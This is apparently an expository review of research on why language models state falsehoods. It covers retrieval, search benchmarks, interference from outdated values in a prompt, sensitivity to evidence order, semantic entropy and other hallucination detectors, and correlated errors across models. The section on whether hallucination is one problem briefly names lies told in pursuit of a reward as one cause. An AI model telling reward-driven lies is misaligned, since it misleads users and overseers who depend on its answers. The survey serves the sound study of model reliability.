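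The researchers tested this with 4,096 codebooks, each with its own substitutions for the same 40 symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook, some used one to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, some substitutions appeared in the lists but never in the training messages. The trained model could recite these substitutions and could use them when the list was in its prompt, but without the list it almost never used them correctly.

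Other models could use retrieval, which finds relevant records and adds them to the prompt. These models did well on the unused substitutions and on a separate test of reversals. Adding irrelevant documents did not produce the same benefit. In a maze task, retrieval also helped agents find objects they had passed but never had to look for, although the agents still failed often.

These experiments didn't test the hardest part of retrieval, which is finding a relevant record, because the researchers always included one among the records they supplied. The models also had to learn how to use the record. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a fact and its reversal together, accuracy on new reversals was only about 12 per cent, even with retrieval. In the equivalent codebook experiment, accuracy was about 6 per cent.

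### How much search helps

A model that retrieves facts doesn't have to fit them all into its weights, so Guo and Li's memory bound doesn't apply to it. Chatbots usually retrieve facts by searching the web. The table shows the accuracy of three leading models from late 2025 on two parts of Google's FACTS benchmark, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

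| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The best and worst of these models differ by 46 points when answering from memory and by 11 points when using search. However, the two parts use different questions, so the table does not isolate the effect of search. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the memory questions all have answers in Wikipedia and were chosen because they were difficult for several open models.

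With search, a language model can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. GPT-5 with search got 95.1 per cent right on SimpleQA, a test of such questions, and about 3 per cent of the test's own answers are probably wrong. The best score without search on *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test, was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6. That score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with accuracy on those attempted, so it is only roughly comparable with GPT-5's.

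A better comparison tests the same model on the same material with and without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) started conversations from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another model asked follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite sources. Outside programming, an automated judge read the sources and checked each claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without search and about 30 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2 per cent with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

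A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Even with search, models still often cited real sources that did not support their claims. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of such decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a few misjudged claims could not explain a halving.

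*GhostCite* (2026) is a counterexample. It tested 13 models on providing academic references, and 14 to 95 per cent of the references were invalid, depending on the model. Turning on search had no consistent effect across models.

### Old and new values in one prompt

Once a record is in the prompt, the model still has to pick out the right part of it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with lists of changing values. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on leaving, and the model has to give the latest reading. In the main experiment, 46 items each changed value up to 400 times, with the updates to different items mixed together.

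Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, towards zero in many models. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. Accuracy also fell when the researchers increased only the number of competing values and kept the prompt the same length. Telling the models to ignore the old values barely helped. Old values also interfere with people's memory, but beyond a certain point, adding more makes little difference.

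The way attention works suggests a reason. When a model looks back at its prompt, attention gives each earlier token a matching score, then turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that produces token probabilities. As an illustration, suppose that the latest value's score is 4 points higher than the score of each older value, and ignore the other tokens. With N values in all, the latest one receives a weight of

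e⁴ / (e⁴ + N − 1)

This falls from 96 per cent for 3 values to 86 per cent for 10, 53 per cent for 50 and 15 per cent for 300. Each old value is a weak match, but many together outweigh the right one. *Learning to Forget* (2026) similarly argues that standard attention cannot shut out particular entries, and proposes a remedy modelled on memory consolidation during sleep.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of list and asked for either the first or the latest value of each item. The error figures in the table also include 15 models that completed only part of the test.

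| | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 3 values per item | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy with 300 values per item | 25% | 3% |
| Errors that gave another value of the same item | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Errors that gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Errors that gave an invented value | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Every model recalled first values better than latest ones. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new associations disrupt old ones more than the reverse. Larger models recalled first values better, but size hardly predicted how well a model recalled the latest ones. Wang and Sun, testing a different set of models, had found that size did help with the latest values.

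Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness with latest values to the architecture, but if that were the whole explanation, no transformer should do almost equally well at both tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did, with summary scores of 178 and 170 out of a possible 188, while o1 ranked first for first values and 35th for latest ones. Some of the figures for individual models are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 and o1 have the same summary score for first values, although their accuracies with 300 values were 38 and 100 per cent.

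### An unrelated task earlier in the prompt

Examples of one task can also disturb another, even though nothing in the weights changes. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified form of attention that learns from examples in its prompt. With many examples of each task, it applies roughly the average of all the rules it has seen so far. If the first task is to multiply by 2 and the second is to multiply by 4, it multiplies by 3 in the second task. The squared error from this mixing is

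‖average of all rules so far − current rule‖²

and more examples of each task do not remove it. Similar earlier tasks cause little error and can even help, because their examples reduce the noise in the estimate.

The same study tested a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on real text. The prompt gave examples of judging whether a film review is positive, followed by examples of sorting news stories by topic. With one example of each task, accuracy on the news stories was 58.0 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent without the film review. With 19 examples of each, the film reviews no longer reduced accuracy, which the simplified theory would not predict for unrelated tasks.

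Going back to the first task was much harder. When the prompt ended with another film review, accuracy was 47.2 per cent with one example of each task and 53.6 per cent with 19, close to the 50 per cent or so that guessing would give. Without the news stories, it was more than 90 per cent. The film examples were still in the prompt, word for word, whereas forgetting during training happens because new learning overwrites the weights.

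### The order of the evidence

Retrieved passages often have no natural order, so shuffling them should not change a language model's answer. Chlon, Karim and Awada measured how much it changes in *Predictable Compression Failures* (ICML 2026). They used 3,059 questions with two possible answers, each accompanied by 3 to 60 short passages of evidence, and put each question to Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the passages in 16 different orders. To limit the shuffling, they divided the passages into six blocks and reordered them only within blocks.

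For each question, they averaged the probability of a given answer over the 16 orders and measured how far the individual orders typically departed from that average. This spread grew with the number of passages n, approximately as

a + b log n

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. The formula accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between context sizes for Qwen and 52 per cent for Llama.

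Their theory predicts this shape if moving a passage by one place matters less the further down the list it is, in proportion to 1/position. The largest possible effect of reordering then grows with

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

which is 1.5 for 3 passages and 4.7 for 60, and increases approximately as log n. Other rates of decline would give other curves, so the fit is evidence about how position affects these two models, and does not follow from compression alone. Compression enters the argument because training rewards a model for short encodings on average. A model can do well on average over all orders and still be thrown off by a particular one.

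The values of b, 0.377 for Qwen and 0.147 for Llama, cannot be changes in raw probability. If they were, Qwen's spread would rise by 1.1 between 3 and 60 passages, but the average distance of probabilities from their mean cannot exceed 0.5. The shape of the curve is therefore more informative than the size of b.

One remedy is to run the model on several orders and average the probabilities. This can never give a worse logarithmic loss than the average of the separate runs. For example, if an answer has a probability of 90 per cent in one order and 50 per cent in another, encoding it takes 0.58 bits on average. With the averaged probability of 70 per cent, it takes 0.51 bits. Averaging therefore always reduces the loss when the probabilities differ between orders, and only the size of the reduction has to be measured. It was 0.15 bits for Qwen and 0.014 bits for Llama. Choosing the best weights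 for the orders, instead of weighting them equally, added almost nothing.

In this test, the researchers scored the answer the model preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct. The gain therefore measures how much the model's confidence varies with order and does not show that averaging makes its answers more accurate. Averaging also cannot supply evidence missing from the passages.

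Chlon and colleagues propose a rule for when a model should abstain. In a test on 528 questions, a fine-tuned Gemma model declined to answer 24 per cent, and they put its hallucination rate at no more than 0.7 per cent. But the rule used the correct answers to decide when the model should respond. In practice it would need another way to check answers, such as a database or a software test.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the content of the records matters. Every prompt contained four passages, and the researchers randomly varied how many supported the answer. Increasing the number of supporting passages from zero to three lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 45.6 points.

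### Exact storage, inexact retrieval

The original diagnosis was that networks lose detail when they compress and confuse things they treat as similar. Putting a record in the prompt removes only the first cause. The tests with changing values separate the two almost completely, because the right value was always available in full and fewer than 1 per cent of the errors were invented values. Models mostly returned a real value from the wrong time, or nothing. As with GPT-4.1's mistakes about objects and their locations, the confusion did not require lossy storage. It can also arise when a system selects exact records by how well they match.

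The invented details in *HalluHard* are harder to explain. When a model cites a real paper for something the paper does not contain, it may be filling in what such papers usually report, as it would when answering from memory, or it may have misread the text. Fan and colleagues did not trace the source of the false details, and the two causes need different remedies.

The success of retrieval is also weaker evidence than it seems that compression causes these errors. Putting the facts in the prompt fixes the reversal curse, but so does training on reversed text, which leaves everything in the weights. In that case, the model had never learned to use the fact in the direction the question required.

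## How far errors can be predicted in advance

A chatbot that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one each time. A forecaster can try to predict the specific wrong answer if it repeats, but can at best estimate how often the model will be wrong if its answers vary. Users who ask again can notice answers that vary, but a repeated falsehood will look more reliable to them.

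### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split a predictor's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the predictor's average answer and the average true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the predictor's answers from their average. Noise is the variance of the true value, which no predictor can remove.

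For example, suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 18°C or 22°C, and a model forecasts 21°C half the time and 25°C the other half. Its average forecast is 23°C, 3 degrees above the average outcome, so bias² is 9. The forecasts and the outcomes each lie 2 degrees either side of their own average, so the variance and the noise are both 4. The expected squared error is the sum of the three, 17. Averaging many forecasts would remove the variance and reduce the error to 13, but the result would still be 3 degrees too warm on average.

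In the traditional bias-variance decomposition, variance comes from retraining the same network with different random choices. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead keep the trained model fixed and vary its random choice of tokens and, for some questions, the worked examples in the prompt. They assume that there is no noise and report the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

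Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and software repairs, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because on many questions a long argument can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

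Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise even when a model gets much better. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, the total error falls from 18 to 5 while the variance share rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

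*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* illustrates this point with extreme cases. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that we would be in a much better position with a model whose errors were that small. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. The variance share is useful for forecasting mainly because it indicates how much averaging repeated attempts could reduce the error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini attempts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, and the bias did not change.

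### Mistakes in long tasks

Averaging is rarely possible for agents, which are models that act through tools, because an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try again. Their mistakes also tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong step and 3.0 per cent after a correct one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 per cent.

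If each step had a 3 per cent chance of introducing the first mistake, an agent would complete 20 steps without a mistake 54 per cent of the time, and 100 steps only 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster could therefore be fairly sure that a long run will go wrong without knowing where. After the first mistake, the next few steps are much easier to predict, because mistakes tend to cluster. Some of this clustering may reflect difficulty, since a hard task produces many wrong steps even if none of them causes the next. But the study also found that faults in reasoning and planning usually came first, and that most faulty actions followed from earlier mistakes.

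*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of models. Agents consistently took a wrong path on tasks they always failed. On tasks they sometimes completed, failed runs gradually drifted away from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs shared. *Locating Hidden Failures* instead emphasises a first mistake that spreads, but the two studies measured different things, since an agent can depart from the usual sequence without making a mistake at any particular step. Both kinds of failure also appeared in *Humanity's First Exam*, about equally often.

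### Semantic entropy

When several attempts are possible, their disagreement can serve as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample several answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. The simplest version of their measure is

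semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups.

One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated form of a protein. Suppose that five out of ten answers say this in various ways, three say KRAS G12D, and two name the same unrelated protein. The semantic entropy is

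−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 1.49 bits

If all ten answers meant G12C, the correct answer, the semantic entropy would be zero. A measure that treated ten different wordings as ten different answers would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and raise a false alarm. But the semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers said G12D, so it would not distinguish the false answer from the true one.

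Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that fills a gap in its memory with the same plausible detail every time confabulates in the more usual sense, but not in theirs. Semantic entropy would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it would miss a model that always names Kim Jong Un as a famous North Korean singer. The method is therefore especially likely to miss the errors whose content is easiest to predict from common patterns.

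Researchers usually score such methods by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The AUROC includes all wrong answers, even those the model gives consistently, which semantic entropy isn't designed to find.

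Its grouping step can also go wrong. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, although most people would have accepted either.

### Later detectors

Later tests have been less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main open models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods that need only a model's outputs and token probabilities. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations, to look for false names and other details in long answers. The table compares AUROC scores.

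| Study and material | Semantic entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, question answering | 0.59–0.66 | 0.74–0.81 (the probe SAPLMA) |
| Pawar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on seven datasets | 0.48–0.62 | 0.67–0.81 (best method for each dataset) |
| *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, two Llama models | 0.68–0.71 | 0.90–0.93 (a LoRA probe) |

These probes had an advantage, at least in the study by Li and colleagues, because they were trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. In the 2024 study, semantic entropy beat a simple trained classifier, which did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. Semantic entropy's performance also varies by subject. For one small Llama model, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.88 on trivia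 and 0.69 on medical questions. No group of detectors was best everywhere in *OpenHalDet*, and none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 on summaries.

Pawar and colleagues found many consistent errors. When a question led to hallucinations, all the sampled answers fell into one group in a share of cases that ranged from 39 per cent for ambiguous questions to 99 per cent for financial summaries. The 99 per cent figure probably exaggerates the consistency, because they grouped answers by the cosine between the answers' representations, and two summaries that differ in one number can easily pass as equivalent. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a measure that used the same cosines without sorting answers into groups scored 0.75, so the answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping had hidden.

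Token probabilities helped with some of the remaining cases, but not with errors that a model made consistently and confidently. Among answers in a single group, 21 to 56 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the typical correct answer.

A probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The better probe for the larger Llama model caught 78 per cent of the false details at a setting that also flagged 10 per cent of the correct ones. If 5 per cent of details were false, it would flag 3.9 false details and 9.5 correct ones in every hundred, so about seven in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

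### Forecasting success from the question

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast success from the question alone, unlike detectors, which examine an answer after the model has produced it. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a separate program to predict success from these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

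The same scales describe a model's abilities. An ability of 4 means the model gets about half the questions at level 4 right. A distilled DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical problems in one school mathematics test demand levels of 2 and 1 on these two scales, and the model got 90.5 per cent of that test right. On an olympiad test with demands around 4 and 5, it got 13.3 per cent. Overall accuracy on a mixed test would not show this difference.

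Forecasting results is harder on material unlike the training questions. The table gives average AUROC scores for the forecasts based on demands and for a language model fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text.

| Test questions | From rated demands | From a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | Lower |

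The forecast probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The fall in AUROC was larger for models trained to reason. In the study's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) attribute the general decline mainly to gaps in the training questions. Few of those questions were too hard for the best models, and the demands of some benchmarks hardly overlapped with those of the others.

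An AUROC of 0.75 may also be closer to the best achievable score than it seems, because randomness in a model's answers limits how well anyone can forecast its success. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a test and a 50 per cent chance for each question in the harder half. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would still score only 0.74 if the model attempted each question once.

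These forecasts are useful for deciding which model to use for a task, but they provide little support for theories of interference or compression. They mostly refine the expectation that difficult questions cause more errors, and they don't predict which wrong answer a model will give. They would also be less accurate on *Humanity's First Exam*, where models often failed only one of four equally demanding versions of a question. The scale for unusualness is the most closely related to the theories about training data, since McCoy and colleagues predicted that rare tasks would be harder.

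### When models make the same mistake

Other models' answers can also help predict a model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common.

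Different models may make similar errors because they learn the same misconceptions from the same text, favour the same common patterns, or train on one another's outputs. Mistakes in the tests may also make accurate models look especially alike in their errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong.

Shared errors make agreement between models weak evidence of truth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem in a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both accept a false claim is

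p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that half of all claims are false, and that each model accepts every true claim and 20 per cent of the false ones. A claim that one model accepts then has a 16.7 per cent chance of being false. The table shows how much this chance falls when a second model also accepts the claim.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Chance that a jointly accepted claim is false |
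|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The two middle values are the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families and from the same family when they read the models' judgments from internal representations. In the illustration, choosing a checker from another family removes only a small part of the risk. The measured difference was also small, with pairs from the same family jointly accepting 9.8 per cent of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. In the worst case for the models' written judgments, 37 per cent of the claims that two models accepted were false.

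Adding more models has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Voting among models, like averaging one model's attempts, removes the errors that vary and leaves the ones they share.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. A detector trained on examples of shared errors scored an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to the subject.

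### Explanations after the fact

One objection to the idea of structured error is that similarity can explain almost anything. Any two questions are alike in some respects and different in others, so we can point to the similarities if a model confuses them and to the differences if it doesn't. The shared-feature account of emergent misalignment is open to this objection.

Researchers can predict errors by measuring similarity first. Kaplan and colleagues measured the overlap between invented and real place names before training, and Zhang and colleagues fitted their overshadowing formulas on some sentences and used them to forecast error rates on others. The theory can fail such tests, as when the formula based on raw cosines misjudged the damage from random codes.

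This reply works best for experiments in which researchers control the training data. Outsiders usually can't count how often a fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Researchers can also choose among many layers and measures of similarity, and if they choose after seeing the errors, a good fit is only weak evidence that the errors were predictable.

### Whether hallucination is one problem

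Farquhar and colleagues object to using "hallucination" for errors with different causes. They distinguish arbitrary answers from consistent errors learned from false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. We could not use a general theory of hallucination to choose a remedy for a particular error. The uneven results of the detectors support this view.

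The idea of structured error can accommodate the objection because it allows false statements to have different causes, though it requires a separate prediction for each cause. If a model has no information about a birthday and guesses evenly among 365 dates, ten attempts will give ten different dates 88 per cent of the time. If a common fact is replacing a rare one, most attempts should give the common fact, and other models trained on similar text should tend to do the same.

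A model that repeats the same wrong answer may have stored a falsehood, or it may have learned to make the same guess each time without any information about the answer. Researchers would have to change the training data or the model's internal features to tell which.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, describes language models' false statements better than "hallucination" or "error". As Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* explains, a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing, and what he says may be true. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are indifferent to truth because their designers built them to produce text that looks like a truthful statement. On this view, the same process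 produces true and false answers, so a false answer is not a malfunction. They also think their description is more useful for predicting what the models will do.

The theorems of Kalai and Vempala support part of this objection, since they imply that a model will produce some falsehoods even when training goes well. The objection is also a useful warning against assuming that a model has checked an answer because the answer is fluent.

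The claim that a model is indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, predicts very little on its own about which answers will be false. It gives no reason to expect more mistakes about an obscure person's birthday than about Einstein's, or fewer mistakes after a change that separates two overlapping representations. Later training can also reward correct answers, and probes of a model's internal activity can often distinguish true answers from false ones. Neither fact proves that the model cares about truth, since a thermometer also tracks temperature without caring about it. A statement can count as an error if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the system that produced it was aiming at.

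### What a fair prediction would require

To test whether common facts replace rare ones in a new model, researchers could choose 500 rare facts, each with a more common rival. Before asking the model each question, they would record how likely they think a wrong answer is and what they expect that answer to be. They would also have to decide in advance how to measure similarity and which layer of the model to use.

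The researchers would then ask each question at least ten times and score separately the predictions of how often the model errs and which false answer it gives most often. A theory might correctly predict that the model will be wrong 70 per cent of the time but misidentify the most frequent false answer, or identify that answer but greatly overestimate how often it appears. Publishing all 500 predictions would prevent the researchers from reporting only the successes.

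The similarity theory's predictions would have to beat those of simpler methods. One could use only the rated difficulty of each question, and another could always predict the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequently mentioned country. A third could predict the same mistakes an older model made, which may be hard to beat because models share many errors. If this third method correctly predicted 45 per cent of the wrong answers and the similarity theory predicted 47 per cent, the theory would add little to the forecast, even if its explanation were correct.

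Testing the same method, without further adjustment, on facts about a different subject would show whether the predictions hold beyond the material that inspired them. To test whether rarity causes the errors, the researchers could train two copies of the model, adding more examples of half the rare facts to one copy's data and the same amount of unrelated text to the other's. They would predict how far the first copy's errors on those facts would fall. The unrelated text would ensure that extra training alone could not explain the difference between the copies.
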